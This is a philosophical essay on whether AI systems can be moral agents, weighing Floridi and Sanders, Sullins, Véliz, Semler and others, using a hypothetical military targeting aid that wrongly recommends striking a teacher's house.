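Floridi and Sanders add only one condition to agency to define moral agency. They call an action "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count an agent as a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such an action.

Floridi and Sanders support this with a case about two agents, H and W, that an observer watches through a hospital's security camera. Each gathers information about a patient, makes flexible decisions and learns from earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but the camera doesn't show which. If the observer would call both moral agents before finding out, they see no good reason to stop calling the artificial one a moral agent afterwards.

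One objection is that software has no goals. They reply that goal-directed behaviour could be added to the list of observables and software would pass that test too, but they leave it out because they want the account to cover groups and institutions as well. To the objection that software has no intentions, they reply that nobody can directly observe another agent's intentions, and that intentions matter only later, when people ask whether the agent is responsible.

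This second answer shows that the definition leaves out the attitude behind an action. A nurse who poisons a patient deliberately and one who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled vial may look identical on camera, but people would judge them very differently. For Floridi and Sanders, both nurses are moral agents and only their responsibility differs. This is consistent, but it means that the term "moral agent" identifies only the source of a good or bad action. Floridi and Sanders note that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could count human beings as moral agents even if they were zombies without feelings or intentions. Carissa Véliz denies that such zombies could be moral agents.

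On free will, they claim that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic, and that they could have acted differently had they chosen differently. The first claim is weak, since a system can look non-deterministic merely because the observer lacks information. An officer may be unable to predict tomorrow's list because he cannot see the incoming phone data, but that doesn't make the software free. The second claim assumes that software chooses, which is one of the points in dispute.

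### A moral threshold for the targeting aid

Floridi and Sanders propose a *threshold function* to assess whether a moral agent is good or evil. The function takes the values of all the observables at a given level of abstraction and returns a single value. People agree in advance on a limit for that value, called the *tolerance*. The agent is morally good if all its actions keep the value within the tolerance, and evil if any action makes the value exceed it.

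Suppose an observer sees two things about each target that the aid recommends: its confidence score *c*, out of 100, and the number of civilian deaths it expects, *d*. The army wants a score of at least 80 and no more than two expected deaths. One function that combines these limits is

*T* = the larger of (100 − *c*)/20 and *d*/2,

with a tolerance of 1. The first term exceeds 1 when the score falls below 80, and the second exceeds 1 when the aid expects more than two deaths.

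| Recommended target | Confidence score | Expected civilian deaths | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition store | 95 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Command post | 90 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Teacher's house | 83 | 1 | 0.85 |

The low estimate for the teacher's house comes from counting phones. The aid attributes the teacher's phone to the fighter, counts her eldest child's phone as one civilian, and misses the two younger children, who have no phones. All three recommendations stay within the tolerance, so at this level the aid is morally good, even though a strike on the house kills the teacher and her three children.

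The verdict can change if the observer looks at something else:

| Observable | Tolerance | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians actually killed in each strike | 2 | 4 at the teacher's house | Evil |
| Days since anyone checked who uses the phone | 30 | 180 for the teacher's phone | Evil |
| Total expected civilian deaths in a month | 100 | 150, from 200 recommendations | Evil |
| Share of strikes that kill more than two civilians | 5% | 3% | Good |

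The program is the same in every row. By the standard in the third row, it is condemned even if each recommendation passes the original test. The last row is based on Floridi and Sanders's suggestion about spam filters. Because such a filter keeps learning, they think it more realistic to tolerate a fixed percentage of mistakes than to condemn the filter for a single one. That seems harmless for email but is much harder to accept when each mistake may affect a family.

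They do not claim that mathematics can choose the tolerance. People set it by ethical judgment, just as someone has to choose the cut-off for a targeting list. Choosing the observables takes judgment too. Most people would think a level that omits actual deaths is a poor one for judging an attack, but only because they already believe those deaths matter. People have to supply such beliefs, which the threshold function can then make precise enough for an auditor to check.

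Another problem arises if the army builds its limits into the software. An aid that cannot list targets that score below 80 or carry more than two expected deaths will never exceed the original tolerance. It is therefore guaranteed to be good at that level, even if its phone records are outdated or its estimates are poor.

### Accountability without blame

The most serious objection Floridi and Sanders consider is that nobody can sensibly hold software responsible. They agree that scolding an app would be ridiculous, but they think the objection confuses identifying the source of an action with deciding whether that source deserves praise or blame.

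They call the source of a morally good or bad action *accountable* for it. To be morally responsible, an agent must be accountable and also have the right intentions.

Parents evaluate a small child's actions before the child is old enough to be responsible for them. A search-and-rescue dog may save someone's life while treating the search as a game. In Greek myth, Oedipus tries to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but does both without knowing it. Floridi and Sanders consider him accountable but not responsible, and see that combination as the essence of tragedy.

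The examples support the distinction, but they are weaker evidence that software belongs on the same side of it. The child is learning what other people feel and will probably become responsible. Oedipus is an adult who understands what killing and incest are and lacks only some crucial facts. The dog is most like the software, but people disagree about whether a dog can do wrong.

In the targeting aid example, it may also be difficult to identify a single source of the action. The software recommended the house, an officer approved the strike, and someone released the bomb. One could call all of them accountable, but the definition doesn't specify how to divide an action among several sources. Floridi and Sanders call such cases distributed morality and allow that a whole organisation may be the agent.

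Accountability has practical consequences in their account. They match the ways in which societies censure people with measures against harmful software:

| Measure against a person | Measure against an artificial agent | For the targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Mild social censure | Monitoring and modification | Engineers review its errors and retrain it |
| Isolation | Removal to a disconnected part of the network | The army takes it offline |
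| Capital punishment | Deletion without a backup | The army erases every copy |

They compare this scheme to antivirus programs, which may repair, quarantine or delete an infected file, and suggest that societies might eventually need organisations to police artificial agents. They also examine the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional association for computing, and think that 15 of its 16 rules for ethical conduct make sense for software. The exception is the duty to improve public understanding, and they doubt that it is reasonable to expect this of every human engineer either.

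None of these measures requires the software to feel shame or fear death. But armies also repair, disconnect and scrap faulty radars without thinking the radar has done wrong. Floridi and Sanders themselves say that re-engineering software is no more a punishment than raising a river's banks to prevent a flood. A river is not a moral agent, so being correctable does not help to show that a system is one.

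A better argument for their vocabulary is that it lets investigators identify software as the source of a harm without having to find a guilty person. This could protect an officer from being blamed for a mistake he could not have detected, but it could also let a careless manufacturer escape blame. Floridi tries to prevent that by insisting that the creators of artificial agents have their own responsibility, which he calls an ethics of "creative stewardship".

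### Apparent intention and apparent duty

Sullins agrees that a moral agent needs no proven inner life, but he thinks its behaviour has to show more than interaction and learning. In *Artificial Moral Agency in Technoethics* (2009), he argues that traditional notions of moral agency are too strict even for human beings. In his 2006 paper, he poses three questions about a robot, each from a "reasonable level of abstraction", and counts the robot as a moral agent if the answer to all three is yes.

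He asks whether the robot is *significantly autonomous*, meaning that no other agent or user directly controls it. The better the robot achieves its own goals and tasks, the more agency it has. Bacteria and computer viruses also act without direct control, so autonomy is only a first condition for moral agency.

Sullins then asks whether the robot's behaviour is *intentional*. It meets this condition, even if the robot has no real intentions, when it is so complex that observers have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm. Sullins points out that nobody can prove beyond dispute that even other humans have intentions in the strongest sense.

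Last, he asks whether the robot is *in a position of responsibility*. It is if observers can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. Here too, the robot may only appear to believe that it has this duty.

Sullins's main example is a robot nurse for elderly people. A human nurse is a moral agent with duties to her patients. A robot would also be a moral agent if it cared for them without direct control, seemed to act deliberately, and had programming complex enough to understand its role in the health system. Sullins acknowledged that no such machine was available. The guide dog, which he uses to show that a technology can deserve praise, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. A well-trained dog will refuse to step into the road when a car is coming, even if its owner tells it to. A natural explanation is that the dog wants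 to keep its owner safe and that this is its job.

Sullins's first question excludes remotely controlled machines. It is less obvious how his questions apply to software that recommends an attack but cannot carry it out.

| | No direct control | Apparent intention | Apparent duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely controlled drone | No | No, the operator's intention explains its behaviour | No |
| Targeting aid | For the list, but not for the strike | Probably not | Probably not |
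| Autonomous weapon | Yes, once activated | Possibly | Only if it behaves as though it owed something to someone |
| Imagined robot nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unlike a drone, which attacks a target that people have chosen, the aid proposes a target for people to attack. It fails the first question if the relevant action is the strike, because the strike requires the officer's approval. But if the relevant action is ranking the teacher's house fifth, the aid may pass, because nobody directly controlled the ranking.

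Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, offers a way to describe this difference without a yes-or-no judgment about whether a system is an agent. Dung assesses how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, and how far it can affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. A targeting aid and an autonomous weapon could select targets with equal autonomy, but only the weapon can drop a bomb. Dung's account concerns agency in general, so even a high score would not show that a system can do wrong.

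Being able to fire gives the weapon little advantage on the other two questions. A similarity score is enough to explain why the aid listed the teacher's house, without supposing that it wanted to kill her. A weapon that followed a truck for an hour and waited until the truck had left a village would look more deliberate, though an engineer might explain the delay by a rule about the distance to buildings. So whether observers need to talk about intentions depends partly on how much they know about the program.

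Most autonomous weapons would probably fail on apparent duty. A weapon that searches for tanks and attacks them does not behave as if it had a duty to anyone. A weapon that abandoned an attack whenever a child came near might appear to have one, although a limit on expected civilian deaths could produce the same behaviour. An autonomous weapon might therefore pass where an aid fails, but it would need to do much more than select and attack targets.

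Sullins recommends treating machines that make decisions in warfare like guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to the people who own and operate them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin objected that this position needlessly complicates the question of who is responsible for immoral actions. In a later version of the paper, Sullins replied that machines that are people's moral equals are still some way off, but that people must watch for them and recognise their status once they deserve it. This does not really answer Arkin, because it leaves open who bears the blame that does not go to the owners and operators.

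Sullins is also less definite about existing robots than his three questions suggest. He writes that even the modest robots of 2006 can be moral agents "of a sort" at some levels, but that any machine less capable than his imagined nurse would not be a full moral agent. Such a machine might still deserve moral consideration, so people would need a good reason to destroy it. Floridi and Sanders list deletion among their sanctions, and erasing a targeting aid that had killed a family would presumably be acceptable under both accounts.

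### Choosing the level to suit the verdict

If agency depends on the level, someone who wants a particular verdict can look for a level that supports it. A manufacturer might tell customers that its targeting aid is a tool that follows fixed rules, then say after a disaster that it was an autonomous system nobody could have controlled. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on anthropology and sociology to argue that agency emerges from social interaction and can vary with the observer, so it can't be located in an individual. They warn that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents, since this can shift blame onto an opaque neural network.

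Floridi replies that his method allows many levels of abstraction without making them all equally good. People can compare levels by how informative and coherent they are and how well they fit the data. Stating the level also shows that some disagreements are only apparent. For example, an officer who says the aid learns and an engineer who says it follows a fixed rule may both be right, because they are describing it at different levels.

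The reply is good enough to dismiss a level that leaves out civilian deaths when someone wants to know whether a strike was justified, but it works less well for agency. An observer who opens Menace's boxes has more information than one who watches only the tournament, but finds no agent. If more informative levels are better, agency seems to disappear as people learn more about a system.

Floridi and Sanders can answer that the right level must be one at which humans are moral agents, since humans are the standard case. Sullins notes that at a low enough level, an observer would see only the mechanical operations of human bodies and would find no agency in humans either. It would be unfair to describe people by their conduct and software by its code, and conclude that only people act.

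This is a strong argument for using the same level for both. But the level at which people judge one another includes much more than interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. After the strike, investigators could ask the officer why he approved it, whether he had doubts and whether he would do it again. His answers would affect their judgment, and they are observable too. Someone could therefore accept that behaviour is the right evidence and still think that Floridi and Sanders require too little of it.

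### What designers can see

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to argue against the conclusion that artificial agents are moral agents. They distinguish the user's view of a program from its designer's, and imagine that a table controls the program by specifying what it does in each situation.

If nothing can modify the table, the program may surprise its users, but its designer can see a difference between it and a human being. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They then consider a program that can modify its entire table and has capacities resembling learning and intention. They argue that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even if this program meets the conditions that Floridi and Sanders set.

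A frozen targeting aid looks much like a program with an unmodifiable table. On this view, the officer's inability to predict what it will do is no reason to treat it as a moral agent. The designers knew, or could have found out, that old phone records might be wrong, and they decided how much weight the aid would give them.

One possible reply is that designers no longer have such a clear view. Nobody writes the settings of a large neural network by hand, and its engineers can inspect every one without being able to explain why a particular house received 83 instead of 60. This weakens the claim that a designer can simply look up what the program will do. But an engineer who releases software she cannot explain has still chosen to release it, and may be more at fault for doing so without understanding it.

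Floridi and Sanders can agree that a program's designer deserves the blame, because they call the program accountable but not responsible. Their main disagreement with Grodzinsky and colleagues is about the program whose table can't be modified. Grodzinsky and colleagues think the designer's view shows what the program really is, whereas Floridi and Sanders think every description depends on a level of abstraction.

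### Whether the criteria admit too much

Under Floridi and Sanders's 2004 criteria, a spam filter that learns its user's preferences is a moral agent, because losing an important email is a harm. They accept this, and also describe how a program that plays noughts and crosses could behave unethically. If a company sells the program as a challenging opponent and it still loses after a reasonable period of learning, it may fail in the market.

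The human immune system also seems to meet the three criteria. It interacts with its surroundings, changes without direct outside prompting, and learns from infections to respond differently next time. It saves lives, but it also kills some people by attacking their bodies. Yet few would say that it does wrong when it kills, even in the limited sense in which a small child does wrong by hitting her brother.

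Floridi answers that the criteria exclude most things, because most things are not agents at any level. For example, no one has to consider whether the magnetic strip that holds a knife to the kitchen wall is morally accountable. He admits that the theory's larger class of moral agents is a drawback, but thinks it is increasingly worth accepting as societies depend more on information technology.

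Others require more of a system before it counts as an agent at all, moral or otherwise. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they pursue pre-programmed objectives within rigid boundaries, cannot authentically shape how they engage with the world, and lack critical self-reflection. But they allow that future systems could have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness. They therefore disagree with Floridi and Sanders about how much a system must be able to do, and not only about whether it must feel anything.

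When deciding which systems to monitor, repair or switch off, it is reasonable to group adaptive software with other sources of harm that change over time, as the broad definition does. But the definition is too weak for deciding whether a system has done wrong, because it cannot distinguish the targeting aid's mistake from an immune system's. It adds learning and some independence to the moral impact described in earlier examples, and writers such as Deborah Johnson think machines can have such an impact without being moral agents.

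Floridi's more recent work still separates agency from mind. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) argues that language models work statistically on the formal structure of texts, rather than on their meaning as people do. If that is right, a language model in a targeting aid does not understand what it writes about the teacher's children.

The Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an announcement of a talk by Floridi, summarises his view that engineers have separated successful agency from intelligence. He suggests that people ask what kind of agents AI systems are, and what their growing presence demands of us, instead of debating whether AI "really" thinks. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, on one of his recent books, describes five principles for those who develop and use AI: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, acting justly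 and making systems explicable.

Calling AI an agent in this sense is a weaker claim than the 2004 argument. One can agree that a targeting aid performs a task successfully without intelligence and still deny that it can do wrong. Under the 2004 definition, any agent that can cause good or evil is automatically a moral agent, so anyone who counts the aid as an agent can't deny that it can do wrong.

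## Whether moral agency requires consciousness

Critics who find Floridi and Sanders's definition too weak usually say that it leaves out consciousness. The program that listed the teacher's house felt nothing when it did so, and would have felt nothing if someone had entered the names of the dead. Many philosophers think that, for this reason alone, it could not have done wrong.

The *consciousness requirement* is the claim that only a being with phenomenal consciousness can be a moral agent. Semler separates it from a claim about particular acts, which is that people are responsible only for what they do consciously. The murder trial of a man named Parks shows why the claim about acts is appealing. The court acquitted him after it emerged that he had been sleepwalking when he killed, and learning this makes it hard to blame him for a killing that had seemed easy to condemn.

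But the case doesn't show that responsibility requires feeling, because a sleepwalker also lacks access consciousness of what he is doing. The information does not reach the parts of his mind that could reason about it or stop him. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks access consciousness is the only kind that matters for moral responsibility. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, disputes this on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds.

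### Praise, blame and shame

*A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) identifies two main arguments for the consciousness requirement in the literature on machines. One is that praise and blame are meaningless when their target cannot feel pride or remorse. The other is that an agent without feelings cannot judge moral situations competently.

In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma starts from what people ordinarily mean by moral agency. A moral agent must act and be accountable for its behaviour under moral standards. On the usual view, this requires the capacities to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man is not a moral agent at that moment because he is not choosing his acts freely.

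Himma divides this knowledge into several abilities. The agent has to understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasp basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It also has to notice which facts make a principle relevant and apply the principle correctly in clear cases, for example by seeing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone.

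Himma thinks every item on this list, including the ability to deliberate, presupposes consciousness, though none mentions it. His reason is clearest for accountability. He holds that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. On this view, deleting the targeting aid might save lives, but it could not be a punishment. Himma leaves open whether machines can be moral agents, since, as Behdadi and Munthe note, he allows that a sufficiently sophisticated and humanlike machine could be conscious.

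The argument from shame shows that some responses to wrongdoing would be pointless if the wrongdoer felt nothing. It less clearly shows that such a being could not do wrong. Semler accepts that praising an unfeeling agent to make it happy would be out of place, but thinks the agent could still deserve the praise.

### Beings that act like people and feel nothing

The argument from competence is harder to answer. *Moral zombies* (Véliz 2021) applies the idea of the philosophical zombie to ethics. A moral zombie acts just as humans do, giving to charity and protecting the weak, or insulting and betraying people, but it never feels pain, pleasure, guilt or compassion. Véliz is concerned with *sentience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. This is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, since a being might consciously see colours without anything feeling good or bad to it.

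She argues that to understand what it means to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is. A being that has never felt anything lacks this understanding, and because nothing matters to it, it cannot value anything. A moral reason is a consideration that matters to the agent who acts on it. She concludes that a zombie cannot act for moral reasons, so it is neither morally responsible nor a moral agent.

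Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason. A sentient person who thinks about injuring someone may flinch at the memory of her own pain, and that reaction helps motivate her not to do it. Here Véliz follows Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot motivate people to act morally.

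Véliz writes that for an unfeeling machine, values are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. This describes the targeting aid well. A commander's view of how bad it is to list a civilian enters the aid only as a cut-off, and the aid would apply a recklessly low cut-off in the same way as any other.

Véliz also points out that a killer robot cannot become a pacifist after considering the consequences of its killing. An algorithm that finds poor people to recruit for expensive, low-quality colleges cannot quit and look for more ethical work. These are good reasons to deny that such machines are moral agents, but the reasons concern the machines' fixed goals rather than their lack of feelings. A zombie soldier *could* become a pacifist, since by definition it behaves as a human soldier would. Véliz grants that zombies might appear to govern themselves. Her case for requiring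 sentience therefore depends mostly on the example of the woman's foot, and on whether a being that has never felt pain can treat pain as a reason.

Her claim that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, also fits current systems less well. A user can give a language model a new consideration in ordinary words, and the model will often change its recommendation. Whether this counts as persuasion is part of the dispute, but the user has not reprogrammed the model.

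A functionalist would object that a being that always acts like a moral agent is one. Véliz replies that machines follow proxies for morality, not morality itself. A program instructed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but some other unforeseen case would need its own exception.

She is more worried that blaming software would excuse the people who designed, commissioned and supervised it. That danger is real, but it would exist whether or not moral agency required feeling. It is a reason to assign blame carefully, but it helps little in deciding what an unfeeling being could understand.

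### Action and moral concepts without feeling

Semler imagines engineers who recruit philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability except consciousness. She argues that the robot could still have four capacities that strict accounts of moral agency require: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

Standard theories explain intentional action in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler argues that none of these has to feel like anything. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country relies on that belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but holding it doesn't feel like anything. A lecturer can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. An intention to raise one's arm is more like a plan than a sensation.

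Desire is the most doubtful of the three, because wanting something often involves a feeling. Some theories define desire by the pleasure of satisfying it or looking forward to doing so. Semler answers that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect, not the desire itself. A critic might still insist that only conscious intentional actions make someone a genuine source of action. The critic would then have to explain what is special about conscious actions, and might have to say that drivers fail as moral agents whenever they brake without noticing.

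All these examples involve people who are conscious for much of the day. They show that a particular belief or desire can lack feeling, but they give less guidance on whether a mind could consist entirely of such states.

The robot would also need concepts such as wrongness, pain and equality. Semler takes having a concept to mean, roughly, being able to use it accurately, and she thinks this may be demanding. For instance, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary.

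A robot that feels nothing could still think about pain, though pain looks like the hardest concept for it to acquire. People regularly think about other people's pain without feeling it themselves. The robot could know that those in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

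Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can properly grasp the concept "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares an unfeeling agent to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could draw most of sighted people's conclusions about colour, but would miss the links between colours and moods, which depend on how the colours look. Semler replies that this standard is too strict, because the blind woman has the concept of red, even if it is incomplete, and nobody possesses any concept completely. She can also learn that blue calms people, or infer that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red.

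The reply works for red but may not work for pain. Drivers stop at a red light because of what it signals, and would stop for a light of another colour that meant the same thing. Pain is bad at least partly because of how it feels, so an agent that knows everything about pain except how it feels may be missing the part that matters most to morality.

### Responding to reasons

A man can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander, or a slow one that would hurt nobody. To respond to moral reasons, in Semler's sense, he has to notice that the quick route would injure someone, count this against taking it, and let it guide his choice. He must also be disposed to choose differently if the facts were different. A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. Someone who reads faces badly may know that pain counts against an action but fail to notice that anyone is in pain.

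A robot could get this information in other ways. Someone could tell it that the bystander was in pain, or it could learn which brain processes accompany pain. If it believed that helping strangers was right and wanted to do what was right, it would help a stranger for a moral reason.

Véliz replies that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it *feels* their pull. Semler thinks this describes how people usually decide, not what deciding requires. People sometimes follow a reason that stirs no feeling in them, or resist a strong feeling because they have concluded it is misleading. Semler also cites Arkin, who has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not distort their decisions. This point is weaker, because removing fear removes one source of error but does not supply the ability to notice a family. The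 targeting aid felt no fear and still listed the teacher's house.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise the related objection that no set of rules can capture moral judgment. Semler answers that this would be a problem with how people program machines, not with a lack of consciousness.

Even an agent that recognised moral reasons might not care enough to act on them. People often help others partly because it feels good, or because they would feel guilty otherwise. But most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, so they already accept that something else can motivate a good action. According to Semler, an unfeeling agent could want other people to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than humans, because satisfying them would bring it no pleasure.

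### Whether understanding needs some experience of pain

A person could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without understanding it. Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills to say what else understanding requires. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can conclude from the reasons that the action is wrong, or supply the reasons once she knows that it is wrong. She can also do both for similar cases she has not met before.

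For example, an officer who understood why the teacher's house was a bad target could explain that the phone had changed hands. He would also see, without anyone telling him, that a fighter's old car raises the same problem. Neither ability seems to require feeling anything.

Some philosophers think moral agency also requires *affective empathy*, sharing another person's feelings and not merely knowing what they are. Elisa Aaltola supports this view with the case of psychopaths, who are often good at working out what other people feel but do not share those feelings. Semler suggests instead that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that poor rational self-control, rather than a lack of shared feeling, may impair their agency.

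Véliz believes that psychopaths can report what others consider wrong but have no moral conviction. Psychopaths feel pain, so their example shows at most that sentience is not enough for moral agency, and Véliz never claims that sentience is enough. She cites research in which psychopaths with a higher tolerance for pain tended to be more callous, and suggests that moral agency may require some minimum sensitivity. This correlation is only indirect evidence about a being that feels no pain, because the people studied all feel some.

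Véliz's version of the requirement, which Semler finds the hardest to refute, is modest. It holds that a moral agent must have some idea of what pleasure and pain are like, which a zombie lacks. The agent need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

Semler answers that people's own experience explains less of their moral understanding than it seems to. Having felt ordinary sadness does not give someone an understanding of depression, and a depressed friend could fairly resent being told that it does. People also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Semler therefore asks defenders of the consciousness requirement to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how a little experience of pain would help anyone understand the rest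 of morality.

This demand is fair, but the examples do not refute the modest view. The sadness case shows that a little experience is not *sufficient* for understanding, whereas Véliz claims that it is *necessary*. Everyone who has judged that an octopus's suffering matters has also felt pain. Semler acknowledges that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so she calls her claim partly speculative and does not regard her argument as definitive.

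Semler also expects resistance from philosophers who base responsibility on emotion, such as P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker. They may even take her argument as support for their own theories, since a theory without emotion seems to count zombies as responsible agents. She has therefore made plausible only the conditional claim that if recognising, following and understanding moral reasons is enough for responsibility, a responsible agent need not feel anything.

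Behdadi and Munthe would rather set aside the debate about the conditions for moral agency and ask how far people should include machines in practices such as holding one another responsible. They also discuss a compromise by Linda Johansson, who accepts that moral agency may require mental states but would treat anything that shows the usual outward signs of them as though it had them. Véliz finds dropping the question unsatisfying, because practical decisions depend on the answer. For example, if a targeting aid is not a moral agent, someone else has to be responsible for what it does.

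### Companies and states

Companies and states may already be moral agents without any consciousness of their own. People say that a company lied about its emissions or that a state broke a treaty, and they may go on blaming the company or state after everyone involved has left. If such judgments are literally true, a moral agent does not itself have to be conscious.

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that saying a group believes or decides something is always an indirect way of saying that its members do. But a group can decide something that none of its members supports. Suppose a committee of three officers decides whether to approve each strike, and the rules require them to vote separately on three questions. The committee approves the strike if each question gets a majority of yes votes.

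| | Is he a fighter? | Is the house free of civilians? | Is a strike the only way to stop him? | Own view of the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Officer C | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against |

A committee of three officers can follow its rules and approve a strike that all three oppose. If that approval is anyone's considered judgment, it is the committee's. Christian List and Philip Pettit use votes with this structure to argue that a group can have judgments of its own.

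Even so, everyone who voted has felt pain. A defender of the consciousness requirement can therefore say that a moral agent must either be conscious or have conscious members. The committee is not a counterexample to this revised requirement, because it shows only that the entity that decides can be different from the individuals who feel. This is why Semler does not rely on groups. She leaves open whether companies are moral agents, but says that if they are not, it is not because they lack consciousness.

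In any case, the precedent does little to show that the targeting aid is a moral agent. An army might count as a moral agent because of how its officers, rules and equipment work together, but that would not make its software a moral agent any more than it would its trucks.

### The targeting aid under strict criteria

Dropping the consciousness requirement leaves the other requirements as demanding as before. Semler denies that young children, animals, cash machines and simple chatbots are moral agents, whereas Floridi and Sanders would count a spam filter that learns as one. The basic targeting aid, a classifier that produces a ranked list, does badly on Semler's test.

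The requirement the system is most likely to meet is action, at least on the view of belief and desire often ascribed to Dennett. An officer might predict its output by supposing that it believes the phone belongs to a fighter and wants fighters near the top of the list.

The aid has no moral concepts. Suppose its software contains two rules, one that limits expected civilian deaths to two and one that requires map coordinates in a certain format. An officer knows that headquarters could change the format, but that no order could make it acceptable to kill a family for convenience. The aid only checks whether a record meets each rule, so it cannot distinguish a moral norm from a convention.

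The aid doesn't respond to moral reasons either. It may rank a house lower when its estimate of civilian deaths is higher, but it handles that estimate like any other number. A neighbour's report that a teacher now has the phone wouldn't affect the ranking unless someone entered it in a field that the program reads.

The aid also cannot do anything on Hills's list. It may display the factors that contributed most to a score, but it cannot explain why killing the teacher would be wrong or apply the lesson to a fighter's old car.

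Véliz and Semler would therefore agree that this program is not a moral agent, without needing to decide whether it feels anything. They disagree about much more capable systems.

### Persons who feel nothing

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) go further than Semler, arguing that a non-sentient AI system could in principle be a *person*. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's definition of a person as anyone with two "moral powers". The first is a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair principles. The second is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is good for oneself.

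A being with both powers could make valid claims on other people, so it would be a moral patient (something that can be wronged) as well as a moral agent, even though it could not suffer. Semler leaves open the stranger possibility that an unfeeling machine could do wrong without being a moral patient.

Acting *from* a principle is more than behaving in accordance with it, but it is hard to see what the difference would be in a being without feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that Rawls needed the distinction to exclude citizens who cooperate only while it benefits them. Such people threaten a just society because they will defect when circumstances change, not because their commitment lacks feeling, so the relevant question is how robust the commitment is.

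Engineers could test this more easily in a machine than in a human. They could put a system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, then check whether its principles shifted with its interests. They could also alter its internal states to see which considerations produced its decisions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that people cannot be certain of their own motives, as Kant observed, so it would be unfair to demand certainty about a machine's.

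Robustness by itself is too easy to achieve. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest, among other mechanisms, a monitor that blocks forbidden actions before the system carries them out. A targeting aid with a hard-coded ban on attacking listed hospitals would always obey it, but nobody would say that it acted out of respect for the sick. A conscientious soldier would also recognise that he must not attack an unlisted tent full of patients. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can account for this difference because they require a system to grasp and apply moral considerations across a very wide range of situations, which distinguishes the soldier from the targeting aid better than reliability does.

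A person must also have a good of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar respond to the objection that this requires feelings by arguing that many theories of well-being include things other than pleasant experiences. An artist may care about her work and not at all about her own happiness, and they think a machine could similarly aim to learn or to help people in need.

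They also make a political argument. Rawls wanted an account of persons that citizens with different philosophies could accept, so it should not depend on a disputed theory of the mind. This is a good reason for a liberal state to be wary of writing sentience into its definition of a person, but it does not address Véliz's claim, which is about what it takes to understand harm.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that any current AI system is a person, or that future ones will become persons by accident. Developers would probably have to design systems to have the two powers and keep them over time. If developers succeeded, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively recommend accepting the systems as persons and working out anew what humans and machines would owe each other, instead of giving the systems the same rights as humans.

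### Moral reasoning in current language models

Language models are harder to classify than cash machines because they can fluently use words such as "wrong" and "unfair". Researchers have tested how far this skill extends, and the results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared models with people on five abilities: identifying morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising when information is missing. Models did at least as well as people when the moral features of a case were obvious. But in new scenarios that hid those features among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. A real target file is likely to resemble the harder scenarios. For example, the only clue that the teacher's phone had a new owner might be a change in calling habits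 somewhere in months of records.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It tested eight models on pairs of cases, one clean and one with irrelevant information added, asking for the morally relevant features of each and comparing the two lists with a numerical measure of meaning. The extra information often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists remained stable. This is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy, since a model that overlooked the teacher's children in both versions could still get a high score.

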